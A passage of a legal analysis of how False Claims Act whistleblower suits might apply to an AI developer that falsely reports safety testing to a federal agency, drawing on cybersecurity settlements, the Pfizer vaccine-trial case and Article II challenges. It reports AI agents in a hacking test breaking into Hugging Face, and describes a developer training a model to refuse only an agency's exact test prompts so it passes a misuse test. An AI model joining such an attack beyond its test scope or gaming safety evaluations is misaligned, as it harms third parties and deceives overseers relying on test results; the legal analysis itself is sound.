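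Mann, in *Opinion analysis*, a commentary for the website SCOTUSblog, reads the decision as requiring a falsehood so serious that the government "in fact would withhold payment." The Act's definition is looser and covers anything capable of influencing payment. Most appeals courts now weigh all the evidence together. The lower court took this approach when the clinic case returned to it, and allowed the parents' suit to continue.

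### When the government learns the truth and keeps paying

A case about highway guardrails shows that a whistleblower's case can fail if the government keeps paying for a product after learning of the allegations. Joshua Harman, a competitor of the manufacturer Trinity Industries, alleged that Trinity had changed the design of a guardrail end piece without telling the Federal Highway Administration, and that the new version was dangerous in crashes. A Texas jury found that Trinity had made false claims, and the judge ordered the company to pay about $663 million. But the agency had heard Harman's allegations before the trial and had confirmed that states could still spend federal money on the product. In 2017 the Fifth Circuit threw out the judgment, mainly for that reason. A developer that changed its model and didn't repeat the safety tests would probably rely on this case.

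The Ninth Circuit took a different approach the same year in a suit against the drug company Gilead. Two former employees alleged that Gilead had used ingredients from an unapproved factory and concealed this from regulators. The government kept paying for Gilead's drugs after learning of some violations, but the court let the suit continue because the parties disagreed about what officials had known and when. Gilead had also stopped using the factory, and the court thought that paying for compliant drugs afterwards was weak evidence that the government would have paid for the earlier ones.

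AI developers now have public failures of their own. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a technical report in August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Federal buyers had weeks to read about the incident, but the General Services Administration's new agreement for ChatGPT still took effect on October 1.

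The incident isn't evidence that OpenAI lied to a federal customer. But suppose a developer falsely assured an agency that it kept its test agents in a sealed environment, and then had a similar public failure. If an evaluator sued, the developer would argue that the whole government had learned the environment wasn't sealed and had kept buying. On the reasoning in the guardrail case, the assurance couldn't have mattered much.

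The evaluator can reply that officials who learn of a break-in know that containment failed, but not that the company had falsified a containment report two months earlier. The Supreme Court's rule concerns the government's actual knowledge that someone has violated a requirement, and a partial confession doesn't necessarily give it that knowledge. In Brian Markus's case against the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, the company had told the government about some of its cybersecurity failings. The judge let the case proceed in 2019 because Aerojet had allegedly not disclosed their full extent, according to Global Compliance News' *Aerojet settlement signals DOJ's sustained focus on combatting cyber fraud* (2022).

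She could add that the agency kept buying only because the developer had promised to fix the problem, as Gilead did when it dropped the factory. The Justice Department has also supported relators on this point. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recent Developments Shed Light on the Justice Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative*, the department argued in the Aerojet case that an agency's keeping a contract after learning of a qui tam suit doesn't rule out a finding of fraud.

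These replies get weaker as the public account gets more detailed. If an agency's contracting officer read that the developer had broken a particular term of the agency's contract, and then renewed the contract without asking for changes, the evaluator would probably lose her claims over later invoices. She might still win on invoices the agency paid before it knew of the breach, but the developer would cite the renewal as evidence that the term was never important.

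### Whether an agency can declare a requirement material

An agency might try to avoid these arguments by stating in the contract which requirements are material. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to do this when they buy large language models. The memo, by White House budget director Russell Vought, carries out President Trump's order against "woke" AI. It requires new contracts for language models to address two principles: that a model be truthful when users ask for facts, and that it be politically neutral.

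Agencies must ask every seller of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies can ask for more information, such as details about training, safety filters, bias tests and changes made by a reseller, if the planned use seems to need it. They should then identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract."

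Including system cards on this list could help a safety evaluator a good deal. A system card is normally public and unconnected to any federal invoice, but an agency that follows the memo will request one as part of a purchase and may state in the contract that the card matters to payment. Vought says these cards often include risks, mitigations and test scores. If the developer sends the agency a card with a false misuse result, the evaluator can point to a specific false document the agency requested.

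The developer would reply that the agency wanted the card to check for political bias. Vought tells agencies to focus any request for additional information on actions "directly relevant" to the two principles, and even the item on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, concerns biased outputs. On this view, a false statement about help with cyberattacks was irrelevant to why the agency required the card. The evaluator's answer would be stronger if the agency had also used the card to judge how safe each bidder's model was. A footnote to the memo allows this if the agency includes suitable criteria in its request for bids.

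The memo's stated reason for calling the requirements material is to support ending the contract if a seller refuses to correct a problem. This weakens a relator's case, because it suggests that an agency would first ask the developer to correct a false card and would keep paying in the meantime. But a developer that hid the problem never gave the agency a chance to ask, and a judge might not let it benefit from a grace period it kept the agency from offering.

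The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, uses firmer language, calling the requirements "material to contract eligibility and payment", and supplies a clause to put in contracts. The letter also requires testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before the department puts an AI system into operation. This testing is closer to a safety evaluator's work, but the sentence about materiality refers only to the two principles.

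The letter doesn't yet apply to the management and operating contracts under which other organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. Neither the letter nor Vought's memo covers national security systems, where a dangerous model might do the most harm. The memo also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Declaring a requirement material, however well worded the declaration, can't settle the question, because under *Escobar* the government's label is only one piece of evidence. The label would carry more weight if the agency acted on it. An agency that had rejected two sellers for supplying incomplete system cards could show that the cards affected its decisions. If it had labeled forty requirements material and never enforced any, a court would probably give the label little weight.

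Hickok (2026), writing for the website Lawfare, criticised the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. This is a weakness if the aim is to find bad models, but it gives a relator a small advantage, because a company that reports on its own testing has made a statement that can be false.

### What the company believed

Under the Act, a company acts knowingly if it actually knew its claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court held that when a rule is ambiguous, knowledge depends on what the company itself believed.

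The relators accused two supermarket chains, SuperValu and Safeway, of overcharging federal health programmes at their pharmacies. The pharmacies often had to report their "usual and customary" price for a drug. For many drugs, most customers paying cash got a discount, but both chains reported the higher price. For example, Safeway allegedly charged $10 for a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug in 94 percent of its cash sales, but reported prices as high as $108.

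A lower court had ruled for the companies, reasoning that a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" as the full retail price. The court considered it irrelevant whether anyone at the companies had actually read the phrase that way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach, holding that a company acts knowingly if it believed its claims were false when it submitted them, even if its lawyers later find a reasonable reading that would make them true.

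Justice Clarence Thomas compared the companies to a driver who sees a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds." The sign alone is vague, but if a police officer told the driver that morning that anything over 50 miles an hour was unreasonable, he can't defend driving at 80 by arguing that someone else might have read the sign differently. The relators had similar evidence. A company that managed drug benefits told both chains that the phrase meant the discounted price. SuperValu executives described their discount programme in emails as a "stealthy approach", and a Safeway document warned employees not to put its price-matching in writing to stores.

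The decision matters for AI because safety requirements are often vague. Suppose a contract requires "adequate misuse testing", and the agency's project manager tells the developer that adequate means at least 200 attempts. The developer makes 20 and reports that its testing was adequate. Its lawyers may later find an expert who thinks 20 is enough, but that won't help if the developer's staff believed the agency required 200.

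An evaluator's internal memo can help prove what the company knew. In the invented case, suppose the evaluator emails the manager who approves reports to the agency: "Nobody has run the misuse test on the new version. Our report to the agency is wrong." If the manager reads this and approves the next invoice anyway, he probably has actual knowledge. If he answers that he'd rather not see the test log, that looks like deliberate ignorance. If he suspects she is right but approves the invoice without checking, he may have acted recklessly.

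The email's date matters because liability depends on what the company knew when it submitted each claim. If the manager honestly believed the test had been done until he received her email, after the third of the six invoices, then only the last three were knowingly false. That would cut the relator's case from $6 million of invoices to $3 million. If he had known from the start that the test was skipped, the email would be useful evidence, but she wouldn't need it to show when he found out.

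It also matters who received it. In the case against SAIC, the contractor with undisclosed conflicts of interest, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government prove knowledge by adding together what different employees knew. A memo that stayed within the safety team might therefore be of little use if the people dealing with the agency honestly believed the test had been done. An email to both the safety manager and the person responsible for the contract would be much harder to explain away. (An email asking the company's lawyers for advice may be privileged, which could prevent the relator from using it, though the fact that nobody ran the test isn't privileged.)

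A memo proves that somebody told the manager something, but not that he believed it. He might have replied that another team had already run the test, and attached the log. The relator would then have to show that the log was false or that the manager knew it covered the wrong version. A vague warning such as "I'm worried about our testing" proves even less, because it could refer to a staffing shortage and wouldn't identify any particular statement to the government as untrue.

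*Escobar* also requires proof that the company knew the requirement was material. An evaluator's email quoting the contract would help to prove this too. So would a message from the agency asking whether the test was finished before the agency started using the new version.

The relators who sued SuperValu won in the Supreme Court but didn't recover any money at trial. In 2025 a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims, but that the claims hadn't caused the government any loss.

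### Three cybersecurity settlements

The nearest precedents for an AI safety suit are cases against companies and universities that misreported their cybersecurity. In these cases, too, the government received a working product or service, but insiders alleged that it did not get the security it had been promised.

| | Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | Illumina (2025) | Georgia Tech Research Corporation (2025) |
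|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $9 million | $9.8 million | $875,000 |
| Standard | Cybersecurity clauses in Defense Department and NASA contracts | International and NIST cybersecurity standards | NIST's security controls for sensitive defence information |
| Alleged falsehood | It misrepresented how far it complied | Its software met the standards | A security score of 98 applied to the whole campus |
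| Relator's job | Senior director of cybersecurity, compliance and controls | Director for platform management | Two members of the university's cybersecurity team |
| Relator's award | $2.61 million | $1.9 million | $201,250, shared |
| What no court decided | Whether Aerojet deceived the agencies and whether it mattered to them | Whether insecure software made the claims false | Whether the score was false and whether it mattered |

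Markus's suit against Aerojet went furthest. McGuireWoods' *DOJ and Aerojet Settle for $9 Million* (2022) identifies the contract clauses, and The Record's *Rocket maker agrees to pay $9 million to settle allegations* gives his job title. The government declined to take over the case in 2018 but filed a brief supporting him in 2021, according to Hinckley Allen's *The Future of DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative After Aerojet*.

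In February 2022, the trial judge dismissed part of his case. Morrison Foerster explains that the only certification Markus had identified concerned a contract that Aerojet won after he had already sued. The judge allowed a trial on the claim that Aerojet had won contracts by misrepresenting its compliance. He also rejected Aerojet's argument that the government couldn't have lost anything because the company's rocket engines worked. A developer would probably make the same argument about an untested model that performed well, and this ruling would help a relator answer it.

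According to JD Supra, the judge found that Aerojet had actual knowledge that it wasn't complying, because outside audits had shown this. But he thought a jury should decide whether compliance had been material to payment. The case settled before the jury could decide.

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes claims that the company sold them to federal agencies for more than seven years without an adequate security programme, and falsely represented that their software met recognised standards. The relator, Erica Lenore, had managed products already on the market. According to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025), the government maintained that the claims were false "regardless of whether any cybersecurity breaches occurred". An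 AI evaluator could likewise argue that she can sue before anyone misuses the model. But Illumina settled before any court ruled on the government's argument, so the argument is persuasive at most.

The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* says the defendants reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for the whole Georgia Tech campus, although the campus had no single computer system to score. They had allegedly calculated the score for a "fictitious" environment. The government also alleged that the Defense Department required a score before awarding a contract, and that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research went without anti-virus software until December 2021.

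The research corporation denied the allegations. Half of its payment was restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) called the total surprisingly small. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza had waited more than three years for their share, which came to about $100,000 each before tax and any lawyers' percentage, if they split it equally.

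### How well the comparison works for model testing

Defence contractors' cybersecurity duties are unusually convenient for a relator because the requirements are on a published list and the contractor has to report a score. Two people who inspect the same network can check it against the same list, even if they disagree about details.

Most AI safety tests lack all of this. Developers choose many of their own tests, change them between models and decide what counts as dangerous. If one developer reports that its model gave working help with a cyberattack in 15 percent of attempts and another reports 3 percent, the two results may not be comparable. If a developer reported a low figure to an agency that had never specified a test, an evaluator might struggle to prove that the figure was false, or that the agency had relied on it.

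The invented case avoids these problems because its contract specifies a test and the developer falsely reports having run it. It therefore resembles Georgia Tech's case more closely than most real AI safety disputes would. Illumina is a better comparison for a developer that only claims to follow general standards. Its settlement suggests that the Justice Department will pursue such a claim when the company's whole security programme was allegedly poor, but a claim based on a single disputed test would be much weaker.

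An older case about medical software even more closely resembles a rigged model test. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which makes electronic health records software, agreed to pay $155 million. Doctors could receive federal incentive payments for using certified software, which was supposed to handle standard drug codes from a full database. The government alleged that the company had obtained its certification by deception, programming in only the codes that the test would check. The relator, a software technician who had worked for New York City, received about $30 million. That case also settled without a finding of liability.

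A developer could do something similar by training its model to refuse the exact requests in an agency's misuse test. The model would pass, and the developer could truthfully report the score, even though the model would still comply with slightly reworded requests. An evaluator who had seen the test requests in the training data would have strong evidence of deception, especially if the contract barred the developer from training on them.

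No qui tam suit against an AI developer over model testing appears to be public as of November 2026. The cybersecurity settlements of 2026, such as ILC Dover's, were about protecting information, not about how AI models behave. But the public can't know how many suits remain under seal. Craig and Koza sued in July 2022, and the government didn't join them until February 2024. If a safety evaluator sued an AI developer in early 2026, her complaint could easily still be under seal.

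### The invented case under both tests

The evaluator starts with a fairly good case on materiality. The agency specified the misuse test and required it for each new version, so it presumably cared about the result. The developer's lie also suggests it expected trouble if it admitted the truth. But the contract doesn't make the test an express condition of payment, and the developer will argue that the agency was buying a working model and got one.

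How the agency uses the model might decide this dispute. If members of the public can send it requests, a judge would probably let a jury consider whether an untested version was what the agency had bargained for. If a few officials use it to draft letters, the developer has a reasonable chance of convincing the judge that the test was a formality. Evidence from the agency would be more persuasive than either argument. The evaluator's best witness might be the contracting officer, if he testified that he would have withheld payment until the developer ran the test.

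Knowledge looks easier to prove, provided she can show who approved the report. The person who told the agency that the test was done either knew it wasn't or relied on someone else's record. A tester may have marked the test "completed" by mistake, in which case the developer's first invoices could be honest errors. The developer could no longer claim that once an email from the evaluator reached the people responsible for the report and the invoices.

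The agency's response after she sues could also change the case. The Justice Department may tell agency officials about the skipped test while her complaint is still under seal. If they stop paying until the developer runs it, that is strong evidence that the test was material. If they demand the test, the model passes and payments continue, the developer will say the omission was harmless, and she will say the agency paid only because it finally got the test it had asked for. The response that would hurt her case most is if the agency learns everything and pays the next invoice without asking for the test.

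## The government's power to end a suit, and whether such suits are constitutional

The government can end a relator's suit even when she has good evidence of fraud. A qui tam suit is over an injury to the government, and Congress let the government keep control of the claim even when the relator litigates it alone. Some judges think this control is too weak and that Congress can't give such suits to private people.

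### Powers the government keeps

If the government declines to take over a relator's suit, it can still step in months or years later for "good cause" and settle on terms the relator dislikes. Suppose the Justice Department settled the invented case, with its $6 million of invoices, for $1.2 million and a promise to run the missing misuse test. If the judge approved the terms, the evaluator would have to accept them even if she thought the sum far too small, and her share would be between $180,000 and $300,000. Government lawyers can also obtain settlement terms that a relator couldn't win at trial. When the medical software company eClinicalWorks settled in 2017, it agreed to let an outside organisation oversee the quality of its software for five years. An evaluator who sued mainly because the model worried her might prefer a term like that to a larger award.

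Even if the government hasn't joined the suit, it can also delay a relator's discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side demands documents and testimony from the other. It must show the judge in private that her demands would interfere with a civil or criminal investigation of the same facts, so she may never learn what the investigation is about. The judge can then halt the discovery for 60 days, and for longer if the government is pursuing its investigation diligently. The relator can't drop the suit unless the judge and the Attorney General both consent in writing.

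The government's most drastic power is to dismiss the case over the relator's objection. She must receive notice and a chance for a hearing, but she is very unlikely to win. The Supreme Court set the standard in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Jesse Polansky, a doctor who had worked for the company, accused it of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The government declined to take over his case, and he litigated it for years. Then the government decided the case was costing it more in discovery than it was likely to bring in. The justices voted 8–1 to let the government dismiss it.

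To have a suit dismissed under *Polansky*, the government must first intervene, either during the seal period or later for good cause. The judge then applies roughly the rule that governs any plaintiff who wants to drop their own lawsuit. The judge must give the government "substantial deference" and grant dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases". The Eleventh Circuit quotes both phrases in LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). The government needs only a reasonable argument that the suit's burdens outweigh its benefits, even if the relator has a credible argument that they don't.

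Government lawyers can seek dismissal on many grounds. A January 2018 Justice Department memo by Michael Granston listed several, including lack of merit, interference with an agency's policies, cost to the government and the protection of classified information. The government could plausibly cite all four against a suit over an AI model in military use.

Courts have generally accepted such arguments. Sidley describes a suit about hospitals' duties to emergency patients that a judge ended because the department had offered a "reasonable argument". *4th Circ. Backs DOJ Move To End Defense Parts FCA Suit* (Briseño, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that accused several defence contractors of overcharging for military replacement parts. Still, the department seeks dismissal in only a small share of cases, because it is usually easier to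 decline to join a weak suit and let the relator bear the cost of losing.

### Brook Jackson and the Pfizer vaccine trial

Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial shows how the dismissal power works when a relator disputes the testing of a product the government badly wants. Her employer, Ventavia, ran three trial sites in Keller, Fort Worth and Houston, Texas, according to the trial court's opinion on FindLaw. Her duties included training and quality assurance, so noticing broken rules was part of her job. Shortly before she started, Pfizer had agreed to supply the government with 100 million doses if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved or authorised the vaccine.

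Jackson later described what she had seen to the *British Medical Journal* and gave it internal documents, photographs, recordings and emails. According to *New Orleans*, an account of the case on the German news site pressecop24, she accused Ventavia of falsifying data, employing poorly trained vaccinators and following up too slowly on side effects. She also said it had put the trial's blinding at risk, meaning that people might have found out who had received the vaccine and who a placebo.

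Pfizer told the journal that it had received an anonymous complaint about Ventavia, corrected problems where necessary and found nothing that invalidated the data. Ventavia called the accusations unfounded. No court has heard evidence on who was right. Ventavia's sites had enrolled a little over 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants when Jackson complained, so even serious problems there might not have changed the overall result.

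She recommended that Ventavia pause enrolment until it had fixed the problems. On the day she went to the FDA, Ventavia dismissed her for not being a "good fit", and it resumed enrolling patients the next day.

Jackson sued Pfizer, Ventavia and Icon, the company managing the trial for Pfizer. The government declined to intervene but filed a statement supporting the companies when they asked the judge to dismiss the case. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Truncale (2023) granted the companies' motions. He then let Jackson file a new version that added fraudulent inducement, the theory that a company won its contract by deception.

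In the new version, Jackson alleged that Pfizer had sent the FDA fabricated or manipulated data and left out serious side effects. She argued that the FDA wouldn't have authorised the vaccine for emergency use if it had known. The government relied on that authorisation when it bought doses, so on her account the fraud had caused the purchases. But the FDA had heard from Jackson herself in September 2020 and authorised the vaccine anyway, so she needed to show that the data had deceived the agency about something she hadn't already told it.

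The government then asked to join the suit to end it. According to Willett, it argued that the claims lacked merit, rested on "misinformation" and conflicted with public-health policy, and that continuing the case would burden the FDA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Justice Department with discovery and oversight. Truncale granted the request in August 2024. The government made the request under President Biden and didn't abandon the dismissal after President Trump took office.

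On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal. Willett wrote that although private citizens may litigate for the government, the claims "remain the Government's to control." The government therefore didn't have to prove that Jackson was wrong about the trial. It had explained why it entered late and why it thought the suit wasn't worth its cost, and under *Polansky* the trial judge was well within his discretion to accept those reasons. The dismissal prevents Jackson from bringing the fraud claims again, but the government could still bring them itself.

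Public-health policy is the most troubling of the government's reasons, because a well-founded suit could still conflict with policy. The government had authorised the vaccine, bought it and urged people to take it, and then decided that nobody could pursue this suit over the vaccine's testing. But it also gave other reasons, and after *Polansky* a judge has little room to ask which of several reasonable arguments actually motivated the government.

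### Why Jackson's own claim failed

The government can't dismiss an employee's retaliation claim, which belongs to the employee. Jackson lost hers against Ventavia because she hadn't alleged that her complaints were about fraud on the government, as Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026) explains. The False Claims Act protects efforts to stop such fraud, and the court wrote that the Act "does not serve as a general vehicle for policing regulatory noncompliance." Jackson had warned of broken protocols, breaches of regulations and possible FDA warning letters.

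She also had to show that Ventavia knew she was trying to expose or stop fraud on the government. The court called the timing of her dismissal "suspicious", but she hadn't alleged that Ventavia knew about her contact with the FDA when it dismissed her. Even that knowledge might not have been enough, because a report to a federal agency about a badly run clinical trial isn't necessarily a report about false claims for money.

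Other courts have reasoned similarly. In August 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by a former employee of the medical equipment maker Olympus, who said the company fired him for reporting breaches of FDA rules. *3rd Circ. Won't Give Ex-Olympus Exec Another Go At FCA Suit* (Kim, 2026) reports that he hadn't connected his concerns to a reasonable belief that Olympus was defrauding the government.

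This is a serious risk for safety evaluators, who naturally describe problems in technical terms. "We shouldn't release this version until someone has run the misuse test" sounds much like Jackson's recommendation to pause enrolment. The evaluator in the invented case did better, because by writing that the developer's report to the agency was wrong, she informed her manager that a government customer was being misled. She could have removed most of the doubt by adding that the developer was still billing the agency under a contract that required the test.

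### A model the government wants to use

Suppose the invented developer's customer is a Defense Department office that uses the model to plan military operations. The evaluator sues over the skipped test, and the Justice Department asks the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers could say that the military is satisfied with the model, that the suit conflicts with a policy of adopting AI quickly, and that discovery would take officers away from their work and might reveal how they use the model. The evaluator could reply that a model nobody has tested for misuse may endanger the operations it helps to plan. The judge might have to dismiss the case even if he or she finds the evaluator's reply persuasive.

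The Justice Department has already cited reasons like these in trying to stop a private lawsuit against an AI company. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". It also reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, has helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran.

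On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but not end it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* quotes her as finding no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would give the government the right to end the case. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that in late November the department asked for permission to appeal.

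An evaluator suing under the False Claims Act couldn't rely on Brown's ruling, because that statute expressly gives the government the power to dismiss. If the department sought to dismiss a qui tam suit over a military AI model on national security grounds, it would probably succeed.

Jackson's case differs from an AI evaluator's in that the FDA had examined Pfizer's data, so government lawyers could point to an expert agency that stood by its decision. No federal agency has to approve an AI model before a developer sells it, and a buyer may know nothing about a misuse test except what the developer reported. Government lawyers would therefore find it harder to call the evaluator's claim baseless, though they could still argue for dismissal on grounds of cost or secrecy.

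The evaluator's claim would also be simpler than Jackson's. Jackson had to connect records at three sites to an FDA decision, and that decision to the purchase of vaccines. In the hypothetical case, the contract names the test, and the developer bills for the model that should have undergone it.

The government's interests might also differ from those in Jackson's suit, which it believed would undermine a vaccination campaign. An agency using an untested model may itself be the victim if the model fails. The government might well investigate, make the developer run the test and then dismiss the suit because the remaining money wasn't worth the trouble. The evaluator would probably receive nothing, despite having made the agency safer. The risk of dismissal is greatest in small cases, since a suit over a $1 licence might recover less than the government would spend searching its own email.

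### The argument that qui tam suits are unconstitutional

Article II of the Constitution deals with the presidency. Opponents of qui tam suits draw an argument from it that runs roughly as follows:

1. Suing a company for defrauding the United States is an exercise of executive power.
2. Only the President, and officers whom he or his subordinates appoint and supervise, may exercise that power.
3. Nobody in the executive branch appoints a relator or supervises her closely enough.
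4. Congress therefore can't authorise her to sue.

Companies object on this basis under three clauses of the Constitution. The Appointments Clause governs how someone becomes an officer of the United States, and companies say that relators have the powers of officers without the appointment. The Take Care Clause requires the President to see that the laws are "faithfully executed", and companies argue that he can't do so through people he doesn't control. The Vesting Clause gives the executive power to the President, so they argue that a private person can't hold any of it.

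Supporters argue that a relator does not exercise executive power. They see her as a private litigant pursuing a private interest, her share of the recovery, much like someone who has bought part of a debt owed to the government. Opponents answer that she sues in the government's name over an injury to the government, and that most of the recovery goes to the Treasury.

In the xAI case, the company argued that private suits under the Clean Air Act also violate Article II. Brown rejected the argument on October 30, 2026, because people who bring these suits act for themselves, and the penalties they ask for would help to remedy their own injuries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. That reasoning protects environmental groups but is little help to relators, who sue on the government's behalf over harm to the government.

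Supporters also say that the President has plenty of control over these suits. Jackson's defeat helps their argument, because the more easily the government can end a suit, the harder it is to argue that relators are beyond its control. In *Vanderlan v. United States* (2025), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that the government keeps ultimate authority over qui tam suits, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Heightened Standards and Procedural Bars*. A ruling that made dismissal harder would therefore help individual relators but make the qui tam scheme more vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

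But the government's control over a relator's suit is incomplete. It can't stop her from filing, and it needs a judge's approval to end the suit. Until it acts, she chooses her legal theories and which documents to demand. The Justice Department can fire one of its own lawyers for arguing a bad theory, but it has to take over the case to stop a relator from arguing one.

### What the first Congress did

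The historical reply to the Article II argument is that the people who wrote and first applied the Constitution saw nothing wrong with qui tam suits. The First Congress, which included several framers, passed a number of statutes that allowed them. In 1790 George Washington signed laws that let informers sue over unfiled census returns and keep half the fine. Other laws he signed that year let private people sue ship's captains who took sailors to sea without a written contract, and traders who dealt with Indian tribes without a licence.

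Early informer statutes had no procedure like the False Claims Act's for the government to take over a suit. If the Constitution requires the President to have close control over everyone who sues for a public penalty, those statutes were harder to defend than the Act is. The Supreme Court relied heavily on this history in 2000 when it held that relators have standing to sue, but it did not decide whether their suits violate Article II.

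History doesn't settle whether these suits are constitutional, because the First Congress could make constitutional mistakes. In 1803 the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that Congress had passed in 1789. Many early qui tam laws also concerned small fixed fines, and a suit over a census return is very different from a billion-dollar suit against a drug company. Even so, it is hard to explain why so many founders would have approved of the practice if it plainly violated the Constitution they had just adopted.

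### The Zafirov case

For a long time, companies failed to persuade courts that these suits are unconstitutional. On September 30, 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida became the first judge to hold that the modern False Claims Act's qui tam provisions violate the Appointments Clause.

The relator, Clarissa Zafirov, is a family doctor who in 2019 accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to take the case, and the parties litigated for years before the companies raised the constitutional question in February 2024. The government then joined the suit, but only to defend the qui tam provisions.

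Mizelle applied a Supreme Court test under which people are officers if they exercise significant authority under federal law and occupy a "continuing" position. She thought relators had significant authority because they can enforce the law through civil suits, as members of the Federal Election Commission can. She also thought they held a continuing "office of relator", which exists even when nobody holds it. The historical examples didn't persuade her. Mizelle dismissed the case because nobody had appointed Zafirov, who was the only litigant on her side.

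Companies across the country copied the argument. According to the National Law Review, it succeeded only once more, in another ruling by Mizelle, and every other judge who considered it rejected it.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed her on September 1, 2026. Judge Elizabeth Branch, writing for the court, held that relators can't be officers because they have no continuing position. Their role lasts for one case. They receive a single payment if they win and no salary, and no successor takes over their duties if they abandon the suit. The court didn't decide whether relators have significant authority.

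Branch compared relators to a surgeon in an 1879 case, who the Supreme Court held wasn't an officer. The surgeon examined pension applicants for a fee per examination, and he might do fifty in a year or none.

The companies preferred to compare relators to the independent counsel, a type of special prosecutor whom the Supreme Court had treated as an officer even though the job was temporary. Branch answered that an independent counsel was paid with public money, and that when one resigned, another took over the work. She also rejected the idea that one relator can replace another who dies, because the estate continues the claim on the dead relator's behalf and nobody takes over an office.

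This is a sensible reading of the older cases. It matches the view of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal organisation that supports relators on this question and wrote that "where there is no government office, there can be no appointment". But Branch's reasoning doesn't answer the other objections. A company can agree that a relator is too temporary to be an officer and argue that this makes matters worse, because Congress has given executive power to someone with no public position.

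Branch sent the Take Care and Vesting Clause arguments back to the trial court, though the judges had seemed interested in them at the hearing. According to Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer*, the word "control" was repeated throughout that hearing but played almost no part in the decision. The trial court had already described a relator's authority as "core executive power", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The companies therefore have a reasonable chance of winning there again on different grounds.

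### Other cases that could decide the question

The case with the most money at stake is in the Third Circuit. Two former sales representatives accused the drug company Janssen of promoting HIV drugs for unapproved uses. They went to trial without the government and won a judgment of $1.64 billion, more than three-quarters of it penalties. Janssen has raised all three Article II objections on appeal. The Third Circuit heard the appeal on March 18, 2026, and the case has since gone to mediation. If Janssen and the relators settle, the court may never rule on the constitutional question.

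The Fifth Circuit looks more promising for opponents. In *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has asked the court to strike down the qui tam provisions and argued that the judgment the relator wants would be an excessive fine. The full Fifth Circuit upheld the provisions in 2001, so the court could overrule that decision only by a majority vote of its active judges, not through an ordinary three-judge panel.

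Several Fifth Circuit judges have shown interest in the constitutional question. Judge Jerry Smith dissented in 2001. In 2025 Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan wrote of the "constitutional flaws" in qui tam suits, and Judge James Ho said he wanted the court to revisit the issue in an appropriate case. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote a separate opinion on the constitutional questions in Jackson's case, according to pressecop24. These four judges are still far from a majority of the court, which has 17 active seats.

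Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about whether qui tam suits are constitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his *Polansky* dissent that there are "substantial arguments" that the suits are inconsistent with Article II. Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority on dismissal but said the Court should consider the Article II question in an appropriate case. Their willingness to hear the argument doesn't mean they accept it, so Thomas may be the only one of the three close to voting against relators. The Court needs four votes to take a case and five to decide it.

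The companies in Zafirov's case had until November 30, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review the Appointments Clause ruling, unless they sought a rehearing or an extension. The National Law Review described review as less likely because the appeals courts agree and part of the case is continuing. Jackson has until late December to ask the Fifth Circuit for a rehearing and until February 2027 to petition the Supreme Court.

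### If the courts struck down qui tam suits

The Attorney General could still sue companies under the False Claims Act, because the objections concern only private people suing on the government's behalf. A safety evaluator could send her evidence to the Justice Department, but she'd have no right to pursue the case herself if the department did nothing, and no guaranteed share of the money if it won. Suits that the government had already taken over might survive without the relator. Suits that relators were conducting alone would probably end, as Zafirov's did in the trial court, unless the government stepped in.

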